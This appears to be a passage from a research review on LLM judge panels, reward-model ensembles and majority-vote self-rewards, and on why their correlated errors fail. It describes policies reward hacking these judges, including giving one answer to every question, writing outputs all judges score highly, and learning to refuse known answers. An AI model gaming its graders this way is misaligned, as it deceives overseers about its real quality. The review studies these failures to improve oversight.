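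Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty about cases near the line between good and bad answers, but that the models in an ensemble can all extrapolate the same way far from their training data. The lists are a good example, because the human raters had shown no preference for them. Lists made up about 8% of both the answers they preferred and the answers they rejected.

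A later paper, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derives how quickly the average of reward models from different training runs improves as the ensemble grows.

The theorem in that 2026 paper gives a reason to add members to an ensemble. But by the decomposition, adding members moves the average toward whatever the training runs have in common, which is the true reward only if the runs share no bias.

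### Nine judges worth about two votes

Language models from different companies might share fewer flaws than reward models trained on the same data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. In the main task, MNLI, a judge reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 pairs, and Kohli took their most common label as correct.

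For every two judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, counting a wrong verdict as 1 and a right one as 0. The average correlation was 0.391. The effective number of votes then follows from the decomposition. If ρ is the average correlation, c equals ρv, and the average of k judges has variance v(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k. An average of n independent judges has variance v/n, so the two are equal when

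$$n=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}=\frac{9}{1+8\times 0.391}=2.18.$$

More judges with the same average correlation could never raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already provide 1.96 effective votes.

Kohli also simulated judges that erred independently but kept their own patterns of error across three levels of question difficulty. The last column of the table gives the simulated panel's accuracy. SNLI resembles MNLI. In AlphaNLI, judges choose between two hypotheses, and in RewardBench, they choose the better of two answers.

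| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Panel if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 of the MNLI pairs, and that verdict was right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same pair. Agreement was still informative, since the panel was right on only 63.1% of the other pairs.

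Some of the apparent errors are debatable. Of the 51 pairs that every judge got wrong, 36 were among the third of pairs on which people disagreed most. Disputed labels cannot explain the whole result, though, because the panel had the fewest effective votes on RewardBench, which has fixed answers. The simulation measures difficulty by human disagreement, so questions that only models find hard add to the measured correlation. A developer relying on the panel gets the same wrong verdicts whatever causes the correlation.

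Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families, and the most correlated pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step reduced the number of effective votes on MNLI to 1.94. By a similar estimate, ten human labels were equivalent to between 4 and 6 effective votes.

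The effective number of votes measures how much an average varies, but it does not determine a panel's accuracy. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites a proof that correlations between pairs of judges do not determine how often all the judges fail together. For example, three judges who are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between any two of them, have three effective votes, but the accuracy of their majority can vary widely. In one such panel, a quarter of outputs fool no judges and the rest fool exactly two, each pair equally often, so the majority is right only 25% of the time. In another, a quarter of outputs fool all three judges and the rest fool exactly one, so the majority is right 75% of the time.

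*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found a similar distinction in real panels. The better voting method depended on whether errors were shared by most judges or confined to a small group. The ten judges had an average error correlation of 0.21 and were worth about 3.5 independent votes. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors.

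### Better models make more similar mistakes

Correlated errors do the most damage when judges choose the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a second collection, of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

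Accuracy complicates such comparisons, because two models that are each 90% accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are unrelated. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

$$\kappa=\frac{o-e}{1-e},$$

where o is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy. Their version counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probability a model gives to each option instead of only its top choice. They compared each of 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and κ rose with accuracy.

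Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend, since two good models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong. Question difficulty seems to explain little of it, because Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. The models in both 2025 studies are now old, but Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges they tested in 2026, including judges from different companies.

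A judge that would make the same mistake as the policy is likely to accept it. When Kim and colleagues used each judge's own answers as the answer key for grading other models, the judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same company. In one of Goel and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, and 67% from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

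Accurate judges with correlated errors can still make fewer mistakes than weak judges with independent errors. But the mistakes that remain are harder for another judge to catch, and a policy may find them during training.

### Other ways to count the votes

Panels look better against an average judge than against the best one. Kohli's judges averaged 67.5% on MNLI, while the panel scored 72.0%, 4.5 points above the expected score of a judge picked at random. Kohli notes that Verga and colleagues made this kind of comparison in a 2024 paper that recommended panels of smaller models. Finding the best judge requires labelled questions, so a developer without any may reasonably prefer a panel.

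Kohli tested whether majority voting wastes information. Weighting judges by accuracy and estimating their error rates from the votes alone each closed at most 11% of the gap to an independent panel. Weights based on the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority vote on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that no weighting can make such a panel worth three independent votes.

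That conclusion is too strong, because the formula for effective votes assumes equal weights. Suppose one judge's score is the true quality plus an error e, and another's is the true quality plus 2e. Their errors are perfectly correlated, so by the formula they are worth one vote. But doubling the first score and subtracting the second gives the true quality. This works only if the judges share the error to different degrees and the developer can estimate those degrees.

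In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) try to estimate judges' shared biases without labels. Their method looks for hidden factors that make the judges' scores move together. It normally treats the strongest factor as quality and the others as shared biases, such as a preference for long answers. On UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated chatbot answers, it reduced the average error by 26.8% compared with a majority vote, but by only 9% compared with a simple average. Across six classification and preference tasks, one version beat the majority vote on all six, while another lost to it on three.

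Kohli, who did not run CARE, argues that it must have the same limit as other methods. A clearer weakness is that CARE assumes quality is what the judges most have in common. If they all responded more strongly to length than to quality, CARE could treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human ratings when this is a risk.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses a model from physics that gives each judge a tendency to accept and each pair of judges a tendency to agree. Both tendencies can differ between right and wrong outputs, so the amount of agreement can be evidence of whether an output is right. In an extreme case, every judge accepts half of the right outputs and half of the wrong ones, but the judges split evenly on right outputs and nearly all vote the same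 way on wrong ones. A majority vote then has J = 0 with any number of judges, while a rule that rejects an output when nearly all the judges agree is almost always correct.

With six real judges, the Ising model was 7 to 8 percentage points more accurate than a weighted majority vote on three tasks. For example, it was 90% accurate at deciding whether a passage answers a question, compared with 82% for the weighted vote. These comparisons are with other voting rules, so they do not show that the panel beats its best member.

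When judges accept too much, a simpler change is to lower the number of objections needed to reject an output. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Consensus* that language models recognised more than 96% of valid outputs but less than 25% of invalid ones, which puts J at about 0.2. Each judge is usually wrong about invalid outputs, so by Condorcet's theorem a majority vote of independent judges does worse on them than a single judge. If 14 judges had rates of exactly 96% and 25% and erred independently, a majority would reject only about 1% of invalid outputs. Rejecting an output whenever at least four judges object would catch about 48% of them, while rejecting 0.2% of valid ones.

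AICET's project page, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, describes a test of this "minority veto" on feedback about 366 faulty student programs. The largest error in estimating a model's quality was 17.6% at first, 14.8% with a majority vote and 2.8% with the veto. However, an estimate of overall quality can be accurate because false positives and false negatives offset each other, and a policy could still earn rewards for particular wrong outputs.

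*JuryProbe* (2026) addresses the same weakness in judges that check facts without sources. When several judges accept a claim but are likely to have missed the same error, it also checks the claim against evidence.

### Panels as training rewards

Few of these methods have been tested against a policy trained to raise its score. Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. both trained policies on the ensemble's mean score, its lowest score, and scores with a penalty for disagreement, and Eisenstein et al. also used the median. Other researchers have used a five-judge jury as a reward, and some give uncertain judgments less weight in training. The tests of CARE, the Ising models and the minority veto all used fixed sets of outputs.

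*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgments of several language models, using GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The reward was smoother than with one judge, as the decomposition predicts. But accuracy again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing, because the policy learned to write in ways that all the judges scored highly.

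CARE might have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues tested it on worthless answers that language model judges often accept, such as a lone semicolon or the word "Solution". Across six such answers, a majority vote had false positive rates of 44% to 67%. CARE reduced the rate to zero for two, but it stayed between 37% and 50% for the other four, and a policy could exploit any one of those. The correlations that CARE and the Ising models rely on could also change as the policy's outputs change, so a developer would have to keep estimating them.

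The minority veto looks more promising as a reward, though this is untested. It produces fewer false positives but more false negatives, and false negatives mostly delayed learning in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. With a threshold of four out of 14, a wrong output passes only if at least 11 judges accept it. The veto would fail against a flaw that nearly all the judges share, and on hard questions it might reject every output in a group and leave the policy nothing to learn from.

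A panel can also monitor training without supplying the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 to measure how much policies exploited weaker judges. Each model agreed with the verdict of the other two 95% to 97% of the time. Shared errors could produce the same agreement, so the researchers also compared the panel with expert labels. They treated the panel as a stronger reference than the training judge, but not as the truth.

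A judge's errors can still correlate with the training judge's even if it is kept out of the reward. Eisenstein and colleagues monitored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and with a separate language model not trained on that data. The separate model detected more cases in which further training made the outputs worse.

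## Grading a model by its own majority vote

A developer with no answer key and no second model can still hold a vote by asking the model the same question many times and taking its most common final answer. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this method, called self-consistency, in 2022 to get better answers from a model that had already been trained. It works when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, even if most outputs are wrong. If a model is right 30% of the time and its mistakes are split evenly among seven other answers, each wrong answer gets about 10% of the votes, and a large vote almost always picks the right answer.

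If the model's favourite answer is wrong, a larger sample only makes it a surer winner.

### Turning the vote into a reward

In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote as an answer key for training. They call the method test-time reinforcement learning because the policy trains on the test questions without seeing their answers. For each question, the policy writes 64 outputs, and the most common final answer becomes the label. A program then picks 32 of the outputs and gives each a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO updates the policy using these rewards, and the next time the question comes up, a new vote among the updated policy's outputs sets the label.

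Training this way on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on them from 12.9% to 40.2%. The other five models in the main experiment gained between 5.4 and 19.8 points on the same questions. The gains depended on prior ability. When Zuo and colleagues trained a smaller model separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, it gained 45.4 points on the easiest questions and 16.8 on the hardest.

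The trained policy can also be more accurate than the untrained model's majority vote. After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 68.1% with a single answer per question on AMC, another set of competition problems. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the untrained model's vote was right on 49.2% of questions with 32 votes and 50.8% with 1,024. (The paper labels these figures AIME 2024, but its scores after training match the earlier paper's AMC results exactly.) The policy can beat the original vote because what it learns on one question can change its most common answer to another, and so change the label. In Zuo and colleagues' AMC run, the accuracy of the vote rose along with that of single answers.

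Some of the gain may have little to do with voting. Gupta and Joshi warn that Qwen2.5-Math may have been trained on both AIME 2024 and MATH-500, and even random rewards raised its MATH-500 score. But Llama-3.1-8B, which showed little sign of either problem, gained 15.1 points on MATH-500 from majority voting.

### Wrong labels, mostly right rewards

At the start of the AIME run, only 37% of the labels were right, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose a policy writes ten outputs for 17 × 24. Two answer 398, one gives the right answer, 408, and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 398 as the label, so the program wrongly rewards the two outputs with 398 and wrongly gives 0 to the one with 408. It correctly gives 0 to the other seven, so seven of the ten rewards are right even though the label is wrong. Zuo and colleagues call this a "lucky hit".

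The two percentages are consistent. A right label produces no wrong rewards, so all the wrong rewards, 8% of the total, must have come from the 63% of questions with wrong labels. About 13% of the rewards on those questions were wrong. The rate can be that low only when the outputs are widely scattered, as they were here, with the most common answer accounting for just 16.6% of the untrained model's outputs.

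Reward accuracy overstates how good this judge is, though. The policy was right only about 13% of the time, so a judge that rejected everything would have been about 87% accurate. In the example, the judge rejects the one right output and accepts two of the nine wrong ones, so J is −0.22. GRPO gives the two outputs that answered 398 an advantage of +2 and all the others, including the right one, −0.5. On such a question, the vote acts like the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang built from a model's own mistakes. The useful signal has to come mainly from questions with right labels, where the vote grades every output correctly.

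Wrong labels also do less harm when the model's wrong answers are scattered. If several wrong answers are about equally common, a different one can win the vote each time the question comes up, so the training updates towards them partly cancel.

### How one answer takes over

This protection wears off, because each win makes an answer more common and therefore more likely to win again. Let p be the share of outputs that give the majority answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty. He and colleagues show that the best policy for the current round's rewards gives that answer with probability

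$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

This is the goblin formula with a bonus of 1, since it multiplies the odds of the majority answer by exp(1/β). A real update moves the odds only part of the way there. But if the same answer keeps winning the vote and every update makes some progress, p approaches 100%, whether or not the answer is right.

To check this, He and colleagues trained a model on single MATH-500 questions, with 1,024 votes per step. On one question, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% to 39.4% in ten steps and to 99.8% in fifty. The three other questions they tracked followed much the same path, and the majority answer never changed. The proof treats each question separately, so it doesn't account for learning across questions, which can correct a label early in training.

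The effect on the rewards follows from two formulas in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026). If p_m is the share of outputs with the majority answer m and p_t the share with the true answer t, the proportion of wrong rewards is

$$\text{error}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } m=t,\\ p_m+p_t & \text{if } m\neq t.\end{cases}$$

When the majority is wrong, every output that agrees with it is a false positive and every correct output is a false negative. The table applies this to the ten outputs for 17 × 24 as the wrong answer, 398, becomes the majority answer.

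| Stage | Outputs with 398 | Outputs with 408 | Other answers | Average reward | Right rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.2 | 70% |
| Middle | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 40% |
| Late | 9 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 10% |

The model used to make scattered errors, which the majority vote marked wrong, but it now repeats one error often enough to win the vote. Someone watching only the average reward would see steady improvement. If the tenth output also switches to 398, every advantage is zero, and training on this question can no longer move the policy away from its mistake.

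Tan and colleagues also tested a softer reward, which pays each output the share of outputs that gave the same answer. The average error is then

$$p_t(1-p_t)+\sum_{j\neq t}p_j^2,$$

where j runs over the wrong answers. For the ten outputs, this is 0.20 at the start, compared with 0.30 for the all-or-nothing reward, and 0.82 compared with 0.90 late on. The softer reward makes smaller errors here, but it still pays the most common answer most, so the loop continues.

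### Small test sets and long training runs

The collapse occurs when the training set is large. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, with eight votes per question. At first the policy matched or beat one trained on the true answers. Then its scores on three competition sets fell while its reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in this run dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, roughly one pass through the problems. Even when He and colleagues combined all the settings that had made training more stable, the policy collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

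In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that policies gave the same final answer to every question in a batch, and eventually across batches. This is worse than a loop on each separate question, which would leave the policy with many different wrong answers. The vote only compares outputs with one another, so a policy that answers "5" to everything gets full reward. Triggering this exploitable error takes no skill. Gupta and Joshi report that in one of these runs, the share of correct outputs fell from 44.0% to 2.4% as the reward rose.

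Small training sets seem to prevent this. He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps when they trained on 32 or 128 problems from the same set, but runs with 512 or more consistently collapsed. The policy trained on 512 problems moved at least twice as far from its starting point as the one trained on 32. He and colleagues suggest that a policy can memorise answers to a few questions without changing how it handles other questions. The 30 questions of AIME 2024 fall within the stable range, so the large gain there is weak evidence about training on a large corpus.

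He and colleagues then picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 steps, every label was wrong, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and another competition set still improved. They attribute this to the model giving its most common answer more consistently on other questions, where that answer was right. A better score after self-voting is therefore poor evidence that the votes were right.

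Collecting more votes made runs collapse sooner. Runs with 32 votes per question collapsed within 180 steps and runs with 16 within 220, while runs with eight or fewer lasted the full pass. Larger models also collapsed sooner than smaller ones from the same family in both comparisons that He and colleagues made.

Other rewards that a model generates for itself fail in different ways. If the reward is the probability the model assigns to its whole output, the outputs become very short, because each extra word lowers that probability. Rewarding low average uncertainty per word leads to repetition, because a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

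### Solutions that disappear from the average

Grading a model by its own majority vote can raise its average accuracy while eliminating correct answers it used to give some of the time. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 60% of the time and another 20% of the time. If training makes it always give its most common answer, its accuracy might become 100% on the first question and 0% on the second. Its average accuracy rises from 40% to 50%, but it can no longer solve the second question.

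Tan and colleagues measured both kinds of change. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO-17k and tested it on six sets of competition problems. They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on newly generated arithmetic problems that it could not have memorised. The table gives accuracy with one attempt and the share of questions solved at least once in several attempts. The last row shows their own method, in which two policies vote together.

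| Reward | Competitions, one attempt | Competitions, any of 8 | Arithmetic, one attempt | Arithmetic, any of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.7% | 54.8% | 41.5% | 89.2% |
| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% | 93.2% | 95.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% | 57.4% | 60.2% |
| Share of votes | 27.1% | 31.6% | 56.9% | 62.6% |
| Two policies | 37.5% | 52.8% | 69.2% | 72.2% |

Training a model with its own majority vote as the grader raised its arithmetic accuracy by 16 points, but the share of questions it could solve at all fell by 29 points. Training on true answers raised both. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result from test-time training, where three models together lost the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learned to solve only 0.7% that they couldn't before, while their single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose.

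To see which errors hurt accuracy most, Tan and colleagues used the true answers to correct some of the vote's rewards in the arithmetic task. Correcting every false negative raised final accuracy from 57.6% to 74.8%, and correcting every false positive raised it to 96.0%. Correcting 30% of the false positives did about as well as correcting all the false negatives, partly because there are more false positives. A wrong answer wins the vote only if it is more common than the right one, so p_m is larger than p_t whenever the label is wrong.

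### Remedies that use no outside information

Ordinary tuning mostly changes when the collapse happens. He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the size of each update batch, the number of votes and the KL penalty, and performance eventually got worse under nearly every setting. Adding a KL penalty to majority voting delayed the collapse by only about 40 steps.

Many newer methods filter or weight the votes by confidence, but *MS-TTRL* (2026) points out that most still depend on how often the policy gives each answer. These methods can skip questions the policy is unsure about, which helps when it is also more likely to be wrong on those questions. *SelectTTRL* (2026) chooses which questions to train on, partly because repeated outputs to a hard question can agree on a wrong answer. A confidence filter would accept that answer.

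Ye and colleagues try to stop the model from learning to give every question the same answer. They reward each output by the share of votes its answer gets, but exclude the final answer from the update, so training can change only the reasoning before it. They also show the model pairs of its own solutions, ask for a short answer after each pair, and add those answers to the vote. With Qwen2.5-7B, the average score on nine benchmarks rose from 29.5 to 43.3, compared with 41.4 for majority voting and 43.9 for training with true answers.

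That comparison makes majority voting look better than it would in practice. When a rival method collapsed, Ye and colleagues reported the checkpoint that scored best on labelled validation questions, but a developer without labels could not have known when to stop training. Their own method did not collapse, but it still rewards the reasoning behind a wrong majority answer more than the reasoning behind the right answer, so it removes the shortcut without correcting the label.

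Tan and colleagues have several policies vote on the label together. In the standard version, two copies of a model each write eight outputs, and the most common answer among all sixteen becomes the label. Each copy trains on different questions, so that the two diverge and make different mistakes. When the joint vote is close, the reward depends more on each answer's share of the vote and less on matching the winning answer, and fewer of the outputs that gave the winning answer enter the update. After training, Tan and colleagues merge the copies into one model.

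Training on the joint vote came within 1.4 points of training on true answers in the competition tests, but fell 24 points short in arithmetic. Most of the benefit came from pooling. In a version with four policies, pooling alone raised arithmetic accuracy from 57.4% to 67.6%, and the other changes raised it to 71.5%. When the joint majority was wrong, the training rewards still had an average error of 0.505, down from 0.655 without Tan and colleagues' selection of outputs.

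Copies of one model can also disagree only so much. At the start of training, their joint vote was 0.5 percentage points more accurate than the average copy. The gap grew to 4.9 points 40% of the way through training, then shrank to 2.1 points by the end. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same weakness in ensembles of reward models that came from a single pretraining run.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods of this kind can delay collapse but cannot correct a consensus that is systematically wrong. If every copy gives the wrong answer 398 nine times out of ten, the votes look the same as they would if 398 were right, so no way of counting them can reveal the mistake. Freezing the votes before training would stop the model's later answers from changing the labels, but would keep the labels that were already wrong.

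A policy can sometimes get more information from itself by checking its answers than by taking a majority vote. He and colleagues tested this on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. A solution takes search to find but only a little arithmetic to check. The policy judged its own solutions, and reward accuracy fell around step 200 as it began to exploit its own checks. Accuracy then recovered and settled above 0.5 while the true success rate kept rising. The smallest base model succeeded with only one of two checking prompts, but a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both and improved from just over 60% to more than 80%. Where checking is as hard as solving, the same misconception can cause errors in both, and correcting it requires an outside source such as a proof checker or purchased labels.

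## Judges that doubt a whole category of correct answers

False negatives mostly delayed learning in the arithmetic experiments of Egashira and colleagues, because a policy could earn reward only by giving right answers. Many developers also reward the policy for saying "I don't know", to discourage invented answers. In that case, a judge that keeps rejecting right answers on some topic trains the policy to say "I don't know" instead of giving them.

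Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, studied judges of this kind in 814 training runs with Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models answered short factual questions from memory. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering was the better choice only if the judge was more than 50% likely to accept the answer. Each run trained a model on 750 questions, using GRPO with a KL penalty and eight outputs per question, then tested it on about 750 others.

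Suppose seven of eight outputs name Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire and the eighth is "I don't know". If the judge accepts "Rome", those seven outputs each get an advantage of +0.38 and the refusal gets −2.65. If the judge rejects "Rome", the signs swap, and training pushes hard towards refusing. In that case, if refusing earned no reward, all eight rewards would be zero and the policy would learn nothing from the question.

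Yue and Vance used five open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters as judges. Without an answer key, each judge gave every answer a probability of being correct. With a threshold of 0.5, the Qwen3.5-9B judge accepted 70% to 80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the policies learned to answer everything. Yue and Vance therefore raised the thresholds. In the strictest setting, each judge accepted only 35% of answers.

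If a share ρ of the answers is right and a judge accepts only a smaller share A of all answers, it must reject at least 1 − A/ρ of the right ones. Untrained Llama was right on 83% of PopQA, one of the three question sets, so a judge that accepts 35% of its answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones. Which ones it rejects depends on the probabilities it assigns. For example, the Qwen judge gave "Rome" a probability of 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, but rejected it because its threshold was 0.98.

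### Single answers and kinds of question

When a judge accepted a wrong answer, the policy mostly learned to give that answer to that question. On training questions, a judge accepted its own policy's wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

Yue and Vance checked this with a grader whose errors had no pattern to learn. It accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of wrong question-and-answer pairs. After the policy was trained, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of its wrong answers to the training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new questions, as expected by chance.

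Errors tied to the form of an answer did spread. When a grader accepted long wrong answers, the policy gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. This is consistent with policies exploiting judges through tidy but faulty solutions, since a policy can use the same style for any question. Short factual answers leave less room for style, so the 9% figure may not hold for essays or long proofs.

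A policy can also recognise a kind of question. When Yue and Vance rejected 80% of right answers about certain relations, such as who directed a film, between 77% and 87% of the effect on training questions carried over to new ones. When they instead placed the rejections on a random half of the questions about every relation, there was almost no effect on new questions.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) found a similar contrast in the training updates. Flipping up to 30% of correct labels at random preserved the update's direction, but flipping the same share by a common rule destroyed it.

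### Twelve verdicts

Among the 750 PopQA training questions, 17 asked for the capital of a former state. Llama could answer 12 of them correctly, but the strict Qwen judge rejected 11 of those answers. To test how this affected the policy, Yue and Vance wrote questions about the capitals of 270 other former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama could correctly answer 187 of the former-state questions and all 65 of the present-day ones. After training with this judge, it refused to answer 98% of those 187 questions and 1% of the present-day ones.

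Strictness accounts for part of this. Llama also refused about half of the former-state capitals when the judge was the answer key with enough random rejections added to produce the same overall refusal rate. To isolate the effect of the twelve verdicts, Yue and Vance replaced the judge with a fixed list of rejections. They copied the list from the Qwen judge at a more lenient threshold, where it accepted as many answers as the answer key did, and changed only the verdicts on the twelve. Llama refused 5% of the new former-state capitals when all twelve answers were accepted and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Across three runs of each kind, the highest rate in the first group was 13% and the lowest in the second was 79%.

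A few rejections can sharply increase a model's refusals if the judge is also strict elsewhere. With a list copied from another judge at its strictest threshold, Llama refused 31% of the former-state capitals when none of the twelve was rejected, 85% when four were and 97% when all were. Qwen's refusals rose from 15% with none rejected to 41% with four and 76% with all twelve.

The policies' refusal rates were often more extreme than their judges' rejection rates. Of the capitals Llama knew, the strict OLMo judge would have rejected 84% for former states and 46% for present-day ones. After training with this judge, Llama refused 89% and 5%, respectively. One explanation is that the policy learns roughly how often the judge accepts a kind of answer and stops giving that kind if the rate falls below half, because "I don't know" then earns more reward. This cannot be the full explanation, because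 with four of the twelve rejected, two-thirds of those answers still earned full reward, yet Llama refused most of the category. Yue and Vance also tried and failed to predict the differences between judges from expected reward alone.

After training with the strict Qwen judge, Llama could still name most of the capitals it refused to give. When Yue and Vance prevented it from producing "I don't know" or a similar phrase, it gave the right answer for 94% of them. When forced to answer every test question, the policies trained with this judge were 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the untrained models.

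The lost category was wider than "former states". In an earlier test, policies trained with the same judge also refused many questions about the capitals of little-known present-day places. A second category, questions asking which country something is in, was lost in a similar way. Policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of new questions of this kind that Llama had almost always answered correctly before training. Policies trained with equally strict random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

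Both categories come from PopQA, and most settings had only two to six runs. The effect was weaker in three smaller models. Yue and Vance also looked for it in open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections there did not concentrate on any category. Yue and Vance therefore trained no models on those requests, and whether the effect occurs there remains an open question.

### What the averages hide

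The usual measurements do little to reveal the problem. The table shows Llama's results on new PopQA questions. The reward column shows scores under the training rule, using true verdicts and scaled to 100. Untrained Llama scored 80.7.

| Judge during training | Wrong answers | "I don't know" | True reward | Former-state capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key | 11% | 10% | 83.7 | 2% |
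| Qwen judge, threshold 0.5 | 18% | 1% | 81.7 | 0% |
| Qwen judge, as lenient as the key | 6% | 26% | 81.0 | 42% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 50% | 2% | 48% | 74.3 | 88% |
| Qwen judge, accepts 35% | 0.4% | 61% | 69.0 | 98% |

A developer might reasonably choose the third row. It has a third as many wrong answers as the default threshold and nearly the same reward, but the policy refuses 42% of the former-state capital questions it could have answered correctly. That figure is an average over five runs that ranged from 10% to 68%, so a developer who trains once could get a much better or worse result.

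The loss barely changes the averages because the category is small. Llama knew 11 former-state capitals among the 750 ordinary test questions, so refusing all of them would raise its overall refusal rate by 1.5 points. Fewer refusals elsewhere can offset even that increase. In the test that changed only the twelve verdicts, the policies that gave up the capitals refused 6% of questions overall, and those that kept them refused 8%. The strict judges changed which answers the policies withheld more than how many. Across all three question sets, their policies withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 after equally strict random rejections.

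Reporting refusals by kind of question would reveal the loss only after training. To catch it earlier, Yue and Vance suggest giving the judge the answers on which the untrained model nearly always agrees with itself, then counting how many it rejects for each kind of question, which requires no labels. For Llama at the strictest threshold, such a count ranked ten kinds of question fairly well by how often the policies later refused them (a rank correlation of 0.65). At the threshold in the third row, the correlation was only 0.14.

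Rule-based verifiers' false negatives are also concentrated in certain kinds of answers. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested four mathematics verifiers on correct answers rewritten in equivalent forms, and the verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of one verifier's failures. A policy can learn to avoid failures like these by changing its formatting, for example by leaving out a full stop, but it can't avoid false negatives that depend on the subject of the question.

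### Why five judges lose the same category

Adding judges didn't prevent refusals on the capitals of former states, because the judges rejected the same correct answers. When one of four strict judges rejected a correct PopQA answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it 76% to 88% of the time, so together such judges amount to few independent votes. A majority of five judges, set to accept 35% of answers, rejected eleven of the twelve training answers for Qwen and ten for Llama. The resulting policies refused 85% and 95%, respectively, of the questions about these capitals that they had previously answered correctly.

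The jury was still better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, so it could use a looser threshold without accepting more wrong answers than a single judge. Yue and Vance calculate that a looser jury would have rejected two of the twelve answers for Qwen and four for Llama, but they did not train with it. Their result rules out a jury as a remedy only when it is as strict as a single judge.

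Another option is to leave the threshold at 0.5 and raise the reward for "I don't know". GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which largely cancels the effect of a larger reward, so Yue and Vance removed the division and raised the reward to 0.85. With the Qwen judge, Llama then refused only 1% of the questions about former-state capitals. It also answered 26% of questions wrongly, compared with 16% when the answer key was the judge, because the lenient judge kept rewarding wrong answers.

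### The model's own vote, fixed before training

Yue and Vance also tried using the untrained model's own vote as the judge, which requires neither an answer key nor a second model. Before training, they sampled 32 of the model's answers to each training question. If at least 20 agreed, the shared answer became the key for that question. Otherwise, only "I don't know" earned a reward. The labels stayed fixed after that.

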